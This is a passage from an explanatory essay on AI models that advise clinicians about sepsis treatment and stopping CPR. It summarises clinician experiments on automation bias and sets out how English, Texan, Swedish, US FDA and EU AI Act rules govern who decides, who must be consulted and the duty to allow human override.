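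In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from old records. The clinicians had no AI for the first patient, but for the other three they saw recommendations from a model that had learned from past cases which treatments were associated with survival. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

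Clinicians chose the recommended treatment 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they couldn't see the recommendation. Explanations of the model's reasoning increased their confidence but not their agreement with it. The recordings showed four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never changed a decision because of one |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or postponed others |
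| Consider | 3 | Accepted some entirely and rejected others entirely |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every one |

Half of the clinicians negotiated by adjusting the model's advice. For example, one might agree that a patient needed fluid but choose a different amount, or give the fluid first and wait a couple of hours before starting the vasopressor. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to examine the patient or do a quick bedside test before deciding, which would give them information the model didn't have.

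Although a team can't partly stop CPR, it can negotiate when to follow advice to stop, for instance by agreeing to stop if nothing changes in the next five minutes. An observer who recorded only whether the team followed the advice would miss this negotiation.

The same group then ran a much larger experiment, described in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). They first tested a newer model on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that following its recommendations would have produced better results overall than what the doctors had done. This advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, where doctors were most likely to want help.

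They then gave 228 US critical care doctors up to six complex cases. Each doctor received one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the experts' highest rating for that case.

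| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came close to significance, and a modest benefit is quite possible. It also did significantly better than advice listing options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors from a poor model by leaving them more room to think.

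Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the model. They often improved a poor recommendation by changing one part of it, such as the vasopressor. Seven doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation.

But poor advice did influence some decisions. Doctors chose the exact treatment the model recommended 26.8% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 8.0% when they couldn't, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. The closest these experiments came to advice against treating was advice on which options to avoid. When that advice was poor and listed good treatments as ones to avoid, the share of doctors who chose one of those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

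The expert ratings only stand in for what would have happened to the patients, and most of the participants were academic specialists who had volunteered for a study about AI. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no hospital had adopted any of the AI systems that recommend sepsis treatments, so there is no record of how doctors use them on real patients.

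### Automation bias and the decision to stop CPR

Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong advice because it came from a machine; the opposite error is to reject correct advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI recommendations regardless of quality, while novices relied too much on incorrect ones. If that holds for resuscitation, a tool will most influence novices, who are the least able to spot its mistakes.

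In the trauma experiment, rejecting right advice was the more common error. It would be a mistake to conclude that doctors should therefore follow a stopping tool more readily, because the two errors have very different consequences when a patient is receiving CPR:

| Advice | Patient's true prospects | If the team follows it | If the team rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Could survive | Patient dies | Patient may survive |
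| Stop | Can't survive | CPR ends | CPR goes on for longer than it needs to |
| Continue | Could survive | Patient may survive | Patient dies |
| Continue | Can't survive | CPR goes on for longer than it needs to | CPR ends |

A doctor who follows wrong advice to stop, or rejects correct advice to continue, ends CPR on someone who could have lived. The other two errors, following wrong advice to continue and rejecting correct advice to stop, prolong a hopeless attempt, which the team can still end a few minutes later.

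Rejecting right advice to stop is therefore the less harmful mistake, but it still does harm. Suppose that 1,000 patients meet a stopping rule and that 10 of them would survive with more CPR. Teams that always follow the rule lose all 10. If teams continue CPR on 100 of the patients, chosen at random, they will save one on average and make 99 failed attempts. If they recognise survivors well enough to include five of the 10, survival among those 100 rises to 5%. By the threshold formula, these overrides are worthwhile for anyone who values a survival at more than 19 times the harm of a failed attempt, compared with 99 times for random overrides.

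It is not known whether teams can choose that well. The ambulance crews took a third of flagged patients to hospital anyway, and none of those patients survived. The trauma and sepsis experiments tested choices between treatments. SUPPORT did measure do-not-resuscitate orders, but it gave doctors forecasts without advice. None of these studies shows how often a team would follow a wrong recommendation to stop.

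Doctors can't easily learn from experience whether a tool's advice to stop resuscitation is right. When a team follows wrong advice to stop, the patient dies and the advice looks correct. Patients usually die even if the team overrides the advice. Sceptical doctors will therefore tend to trust the tool more over time, even if it is flagging people it shouldn't. In sepsis, by contrast, a doctor who follows bad advice can often see the patient's blood pressure fall and change the treatment.

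Time pressure may make this worse. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants, who were not doctors, saw a prediction at the start of a task and were less likely to move away from a wrong one when they had less time. In their own experiment, people who had already reached the right answer kept it in 29 of 31 cases when wrong advice appeared. A team could therefore agree on its own view before anyone looks at the tool. However, people who commit themselves first also tend to reject good advice. This would be a serious drawback for most medical decisions, but it seems acceptable for advice to stop CPR.

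## Who has the final say in law

In England, Texas and Sweden, a doctor generally decides whether to stop resuscitation. No law there gives a model authority over that decision, though some clinicians in the trauma experiment worried that going against an AI's advice could get them into legal trouble. The three systems differ mainly in whom the doctor must consult and what relatives can do if they disagree. Separate laws on medical software determine which tools need a regulator's approval and whether doctors must be able to disregard them.

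### England: consultation without a right to CPR

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone treating an adult who can't make the decision to act in that person's best interests. Hale (2013) gave the UK Supreme Court's first judgment under the Act in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*.

David James, a professional musician in his late sixties, went into hospital in May 2012 with a minor problem and caught an infection that left him dependent on a ventilator. Over the next few months he had a stroke, repeated septic shock and a cardiac arrest that took six minutes of CPR to reverse. He could no longer make medical decisions, but he recognised his family, kissed his wife and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked a court to declare it lawful to withhold three treatments if he got worse: strong drugs to raise his blood pressure, kidney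 filtration and CPR. His doctors all agreed, but his family objected because he had survived every infection so far.

The trial judge refused the declaration in December 2012 because he thought it was too early to rule the treatments out. The Court of Appeal granted it about two weeks later, after James had deteriorated sharply. He died following another cardiac arrest on 31 December. The Supreme Court later held that the trial judge had applied the right test, but that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result on the new evidence.

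The two lower courts had disagreed about what makes a treatment futile. The Court of Appeal considered a treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least relieving the underlying disease. Hale rejected this test as too demanding. In her view, a treatment is futile if it doesn't work or brings the patient no benefit, and recovery means returning to a quality of life that the patient would consider worthwhile. CPR that returned James to his ventilator and his family's visits could therefore benefit him, even though it would not cure his underlying disease.

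This definition contains no percentage. In the threshold formula, a court has to assess B and H from the patient's point of view, so it can't apply the same 1% limit to everyone. A chance of survival can still be too small to justify treatment. Hale would probably have ruled out CPR even on the earlier evidence, because of its prospects of success and the risk that James would survive with worse disabilities.

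The family couldn't have forced the doctors to give CPR even if they had won. As the trial judge put it, "A patient cannot order a doctor to give a particular form of treatment", and the court has no more power than the patient would have. Doctors who act reasonably and without negligence breach no duty by withholding a treatment that isn't in the patient's best interests. Hale acknowledged that a doctor's ordinary duty of care sometimes requires a particular treatment, but a different court would have to decide that.

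Patients have much more power to refuse CPR than to demand it. Doctors can't lawfully give CPR to someone who has refused it while able to decide, or who made a valid advance decision that covers the situation. Someone with a lasting power of attorney can also refuse it for the patient, but only if the document expressly covers life-sustaining treatment. A patient can therefore overrule a tool that recommends continuing, but can't compel treatment from a doctor who follows its recommendation to stop.

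Two later cases dealt with whether doctors must at least talk to the patient or family first. *R (Tracey) v Cambridge University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust & Ors* (2014), a summary by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes the first. Mrs Tracey had terminal cancer and about nine months to live when a car accident put her in hospital. A doctor placed a DNACPR notice on her records without consulting her, and the hospital removed it after her family objected. Doctors issued a second notice when she could no longer make decisions, and she later died.

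The Court of Appeal found the first notice unlawful. Because such a notice may deprive a patient of life-saving treatment, doctors need convincing reasons not to involve her in the decision. They may leave her out if involving her risks physical or psychological harm, but not merely because it is likely to distress her. Doctors who think CPR would be futile still have to tell the patient so that she can seek a second opinion, although they needn't arrange one if her whole team agrees. A very low survival score therefore wouldn't excuse a doctor from talking to the patient.

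The court based this duty on the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Inner Temple Library's *Regina (Tracey) v Cambridge University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust and another* (2014) reports that the duty also exists at common law. The court rejected a claim that the government had to issue a national policy on DNACPR decisions.

The second case extended the duty to patients who can't decide for themselves. 39 Essex Chambers' *Elaine Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland NHS Foundation Trust* (2015) describes how Carl Winspear, a 28-year-old with cerebral palsy, went into hospital with a chest infection. At about three in the morning, a junior doctor put a DNACPR notice on his records and wrote, "DNAR. Speak to family in the morning." The doctor thought the severe curve in Carl's spine and the contractures in his arm would make effective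 CPR impossible. He didn't expect an arrest that night, but he wanted to make sure nurses wouldn't have to attempt CPR if one happened.

Carl's mother, Elaine, had phoned the ward at about ten the previous evening, so staff could presumably have reached her. When a senior doctor discussed resuscitation with her the next day, she objected and the hospital cancelled the do-not-resuscitate notice. Carl died in intensive care that evening. The notice had been in place for less than ten hours and did not affect his treatment, according to ICLR's *Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland NHS Foundation Trust* (2015).

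The High Court still found that the hospital had acted unlawfully. The Mental Capacity Act requires doctors to consult the people who care for a patient, if practicable and appropriate. The doctor's judgement that CPR wouldn't work was a necessary first step, but not generally enough on its own. Because the hospital hadn't consulted Carl's mother, it couldn't rely on the Act's defence for people who reasonably believe they are acting in a patient's best interests. The only remedy was a formal declaration that the hospital had breached Carl's rights.

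Doctors have to seek carers' views before placing a DNAR notice on a patient's file, especially about what the patient would have wanted, but they don't need carers' permission and may go ahead without consulting them if consultation isn't practicable. The headline of Dyer's (2015) report on the ruling, *Doctors must ask carers before placing DNAR notices on files*, could suggest that permission is required. 39 Essex Chambers' *Bradford Children and Families Trust v Doncaster and Bassetlaw Hospitals* explains that a recommendation about CPR is a clinical judgement made after consultation, because patients can't decide what their doctors will recommend.

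A family can therefore win a case about not being consulted and still have no right to CPR. But consultation can change what happens. Both families got the notice removed by objecting once they knew about it.

### Texas: a committee and a 25-day wait

The Texas Advance Directives Act sets out a detailed procedure for cases in which a doctor refuses treatment that a patient's advance directive or surrogate requests. The current version is in the Texas Legislature's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023). The procedure applies only to patients who are incompetent or can't communicate.

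The hospital's ethics or medical committee must first review the refusal. The treating doctor can't sit on the committee for that case, and life-sustaining treatment must continue during the review. The surrogate must get written notice at least seven days before the meeting, unless both sides agree in writing to a shorter period. She can bring the patient's spouse, parents and adult children, along with up to four other people, including a lawyer or another doctor. She can explain why she wants the treatment and respond to information about the patient. The committee then deliberates in private, without the family or the treating staff.

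The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life. It must consider whether treatment would prolong dying or hasten death, cause severe pain that outweighs the benefit, seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, meet the prevailing standard of care, or go against the patient's clearly documented wishes. The list doesn't include a survival threshold. A model's estimate would presumably matter mainly as evidence about the standard of care.

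This is almost the reverse of the English approach, which depends on whether the patient would think the resulting life worthwhile. The Texas rule protects disabled patients from a committee that thinks their lives aren't worth saving. But the patient's wishes appear on the list only as a reason against treatment, and the committee can still agree with the doctor even if the patient has documented a wish to be kept alive.

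If it does agree, the surrogate gets a written explanation and a final 25-day period begins. The treating doctor must already have started looking for another doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment. Another hospital may be more likely to accept the patient after a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe for a breathing tube) or the insertion of a feeding tube. If the surrogate consents and the procedure is medically suitable, the 25 days don't start until doctors have performed it. Without such a delay, the fastest possible timetable is as follows:

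| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The surrogate receives notice of the meeting, and the search for another hospital begins |
| 7 | The committee meets, agrees with the doctor and issues its decision |
| 8 to 32 | Life-sustaining treatment continues |
| 33 | The doctor may stop it |

Before the 2023 amendments, families got 48 hours' notice of the meeting and 10 days after the decision, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Fighting Our Best*. The combined minimum has therefore risen from about 12 days to 32.

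The surrogate can ask a court to extend the 25 days. The judge may do so only if the evidence shows a reasonable expectation that the extra time will allow the surrogate to find another doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment. This test doesn't cover whether the first doctor was right. A family that can't find another doctor or hospital therefore has little chance of stopping the withdrawal through this procedure, even if the committee made a poor decision.

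After treatment stops, staff have to continue pain relief and usually artificial feeding and fluids. If the patient returns to the same hospital within six months of the decision, doctors can skip the procedure provided two of them record that the patient hasn't improved.

Doctors have a strong incentive to use the procedure because the Texas *Health and Safety Code* protects those who follow it from civil and criminal liability and from professional discipline. A doctor who chooses not to use it must keep treating the patient until the family has had a reasonable opportunity to arrange a transfer. Hospitals must report each case to the state within 180 days of notifying the surrogate (*Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 166.054*).

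A process that takes a month is too slow to use during CPR. Hospital do-not-resuscitate orders also have their own rules. *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 166.203* provides that, for some of these orders, a later valid treatment decision or advance directive takes precedence.

### Sweden: a doctor decides after asking a colleague

Swedish law leaves decisions about life-sustaining treatment, including CPR, to the responsible doctor. Under 2011 regulations from the National Board of Health and Welfare, a doctor who is considering withholding or withdrawing such treatment must first consult at least one other licensed health professional. That colleague can be a nurse and doesn't have to agree with the doctor. The doctor must also record the consultation, the reasons for the decision, and the views of the patient and relatives.

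Patients can refuse treatment, including a ventilator that is keeping them alive, but they can't demand treatment that doctors consider medically unjustified. Relatives can describe what an adult patient would have wanted but can't make the decision. Patients also can't appoint someone to make it, because a 2017 law on powers of attorney excludes medical treatment. A family that disagrees can complain to the health inspectorate, but a complaint after a failed resuscitation can't help the patient.

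England and Sweden both require consultation, but for somewhat different purposes, and a doctor who relies on a model probably needs both kinds. A colleague can correct p in the threshold formula, being more likely to notice that someone has entered the wrong heart rhythm or that the model was built for a different kind of patient. A daughter can help with B and H because she is more likely to know whether her father would have wanted to survive with severe brain damage.

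### When American law regulates the software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts clinical decision support from device regulation if it passes all four parts of a test. The left column below paraphrases the test in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The right column applies the agency's interpretation to software that recommends stopping CPR.

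| To be exempt, the software must | Software that recommends stopping CPR |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images or signals | Fails if it reads a heart or brain-wave tracing, but passes if staff enter the rhythm, age and times |
| Display or analyse medical information | Passes if it uses only facts of that kind |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Probably fails if it gives a single instruction to stop |
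| Let the professional review the basis for its recommendation and not rely primarily on it | Fails, because there is too little time during CPR |

The FDA published a revised version of this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version, which it still lists as final. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to treat time-critical decisions as a problem under the third part of the test and now does so under the fourth. Software has to pass all four parts, so the practical result is the same.

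The agency reasons that time pressure makes automation bias worse. The statute doesn't mention time, and the guidance isn't legally binding, so a developer could challenge this interpretation in court.

As Covington notes, the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". CPR obviously qualifies, but it is less clear whether the decision to turn off a ventilator several days later does. The guidance's examples suggest a broad meaning, since they include software that uses daily measurements to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital.

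Two other examples concern predictions of death. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it to plan treatment and discuss it with patients. It does intend to regulate software that uses nearly real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide an immediate response. A program that calculated GO-FAR for an unhurried conversation about a DNACPR order would be more like the transplant software, while a program like SCARS-1, used while the team is still giving CPR, would be more like the software that guides an immediate response.

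The FDA makes an exception for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise passes the test. The exception is unlikely to help a tool that recommends withdrawing life support, because doctors and families often disagree about whether stopping is the only appropriate option.

The test applies to software, not to a rule printed on a card. An ambulance service could give its crews the three questions of the universal rule on paper, but an app that asked the same questions and displayed "stop" could count as a medical device. Both would miss the same survivors. (The FDA can authorise a device for sale, so failing the test doesn't mean a tool is banned.)

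A separate discrimination rule, issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, also covers the paper card. It bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", automated or not. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use information about these characteristics and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

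A hospital that used the Japanese checklist with a cut-off at age 68 would have to examine that criterion, although the rule doesn't automatically forbid it. The specific duty to look for race as an input wouldn't identify the problem with a score like SOFA, which overestimated the risk of death for Black patients even though it doesn't use race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a score, but a hospital would have to compare predictions with outcomes in each group to find the problem. The 2024 disability rule applies separately to the treatment decision.

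### The European duty to make an override possible

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A resuscitation model could qualify in two ways. The first is as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device rules put software that informs treatment decisions in the highest risk class if those decisions may cause death, as a decision to stop CPR can. The second is through the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. A model that decided which emergency patients got a ventilator first might qualify this way.

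The simplest stopping rules probably don't count as AI under the Act, because people wrote every step. SCARS-1 is different, because software derived it from patient records.

The EU has postponed the duties for both groups. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

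Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The hospital must give this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

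The right to reverse an output is of little use once a team has stopped CPR, so a careful developer would make the tool easiest to override before anyone acts on its output. For example, the screen could show the estimate and its margin of error first, then a question for the doctor about whether there is a treatable cause, and only then any advice to stop.

Article 14 also doesn't require a second opinion for medical tools, though it does require at least two people to confirm an identification made by remote biometric systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Swedish doctors would still have to consult a colleague under their own country's rules. English hospitals are outside the EU and follow British device law.

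### A model recommends stopping

Suppose a 70-year-old man's heart stops on a hospital ward. After 20 minutes of CPR, a model estimates his chance of survival at 0.7%. The hospital's threshold is 1%, so the screen shows a recommendation to stop. His daughter is waiting outside the room.

First, suppose the doctor stops and the man dies. His daughter says she would have wanted the team to continue. In England and Sweden she had no right to insist on it. In Texas she might argue that the doctor had refused a surrogate's treatment decision and should have gone through the committee. That seems a poor reading of the procedure, because it requires a week's notice, but no court appears to have ruled on the question in a case like this. The doctor also couldn't claim the special protection for following the procedure.

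The doctor is responsible for the decision in all three places and can't defend it just by saying that the model recommended it. In an English negligence claim, the court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have stopped CPR, and whether their reasons were logical. A Texas court would ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. The model's advice would be evidence, but so would signs that it was wrong, such as a patient who was still moving during CPR. If most hospitals eventually use such models, a doctor who never looks at one might also seem careless. No court appears to have decided how much weight to give a resuscitation model's advice.

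The daughter would find it even harder to prove that the decision caused her father's death. In England and Texas, the family generally has to show that he would probably have survived with proper care, meaning that his chance was above 50%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused damages for the loss of a smaller chance of recovery, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar position in *Kramer v Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993). Sweden compensates injured patients without proof of negligence, but they or their families still have to show that the care probably caused the injury.

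This matters for a tool with a low survival threshold. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients over several years, 2% of whom would have survived with more CPR. If doctors always follow its advice, 20 people die who would have lived. But each family can show only that their relative had a 2% chance, so none can win damages on that evidence. A family could do better by proving a specific mistake, such as someone recording asystole when the monitor showed a rhythm that a shock would probably have corrected. Otherwise, the threat of lawsuits gives a hospital little reason to check whether its threshold is too high.

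In England the daughter might have a stronger claim that she should have been consulted. She was just outside, and a nurse could perhaps have asked her in less than a minute what her father would have wanted. *Winspear* concerned a notice written hours before anyone expected an arrest, so it doesn't settle whether consulting her during CPR was practicable.

The hospital is responsible for choosing the tool, training staff to use it and setting the threshold. In the United States it must also comply with the discrimination rule. The developer may be liable if the software was defective, for instance because it underestimated survival among patients with low estimates, as an early version of the Swedish update did. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product for liability purposes and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive can make a defect easier to prove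 in technically complex cases, but the family still has to connect the defect to the death.

Now suppose the doctor ignores the advice and the man's heart restarts, but he is left in a coma. This time his daughter objects because she thinks he would have refused CPR. In England, continuing was unlawful if the doctor knew of a valid refusal. Without one, the doctor has a defence if they took reasonable steps to check that the man couldn't decide and reasonably believed that CPR was in his best interests. In Texas, a doctor who didn't know about an advance directive isn't liable for not following it. Overriding the model isn't in itself a legal wrong in any of these places, and European law will require developers to make it possible. The doctor would still be wise to record why the team continued.

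The dispute could change again a week later. A second model forecasts a poor recovery, and the doctor wants to withdraw the ventilator, but the daughter now wants more time.

| Place | Who decides | What the daughter can do |
|---|---|---|
| England | The doctors, or the Court of Protection if they can't resolve the dispute with her | Argue that continued ventilation is in his best interests, though the court can't order doctors to provide it |
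| Texas | The doctor, if the committee agrees | Attend the meeting, seek a transfer and ask a court for more time |
| Sweden | The doctor, after consulting a colleague | Describe what her father would have wanted and complain to the inspectorate |

The forecast would be harder to use in Texas, because a "poor outcome" usually includes severe disability as well as death. An English judge could consider a forecast of severe disability and ask whether this man would have found such a life worthwhile. A Texas committee can't base its decision on his likely quality of life, so it would need a separate estimate of whether he would survive.

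It is also unclear whether the doctor would have to tell the daughter that a model influenced the decision. *Tracey* requires doctors to tell patients about a DNACPR decision, but doesn't mention software. The AI Act will require hospitals to tell people when a system on its list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them. This duty doesn't cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the daughter might never learn that it was used.
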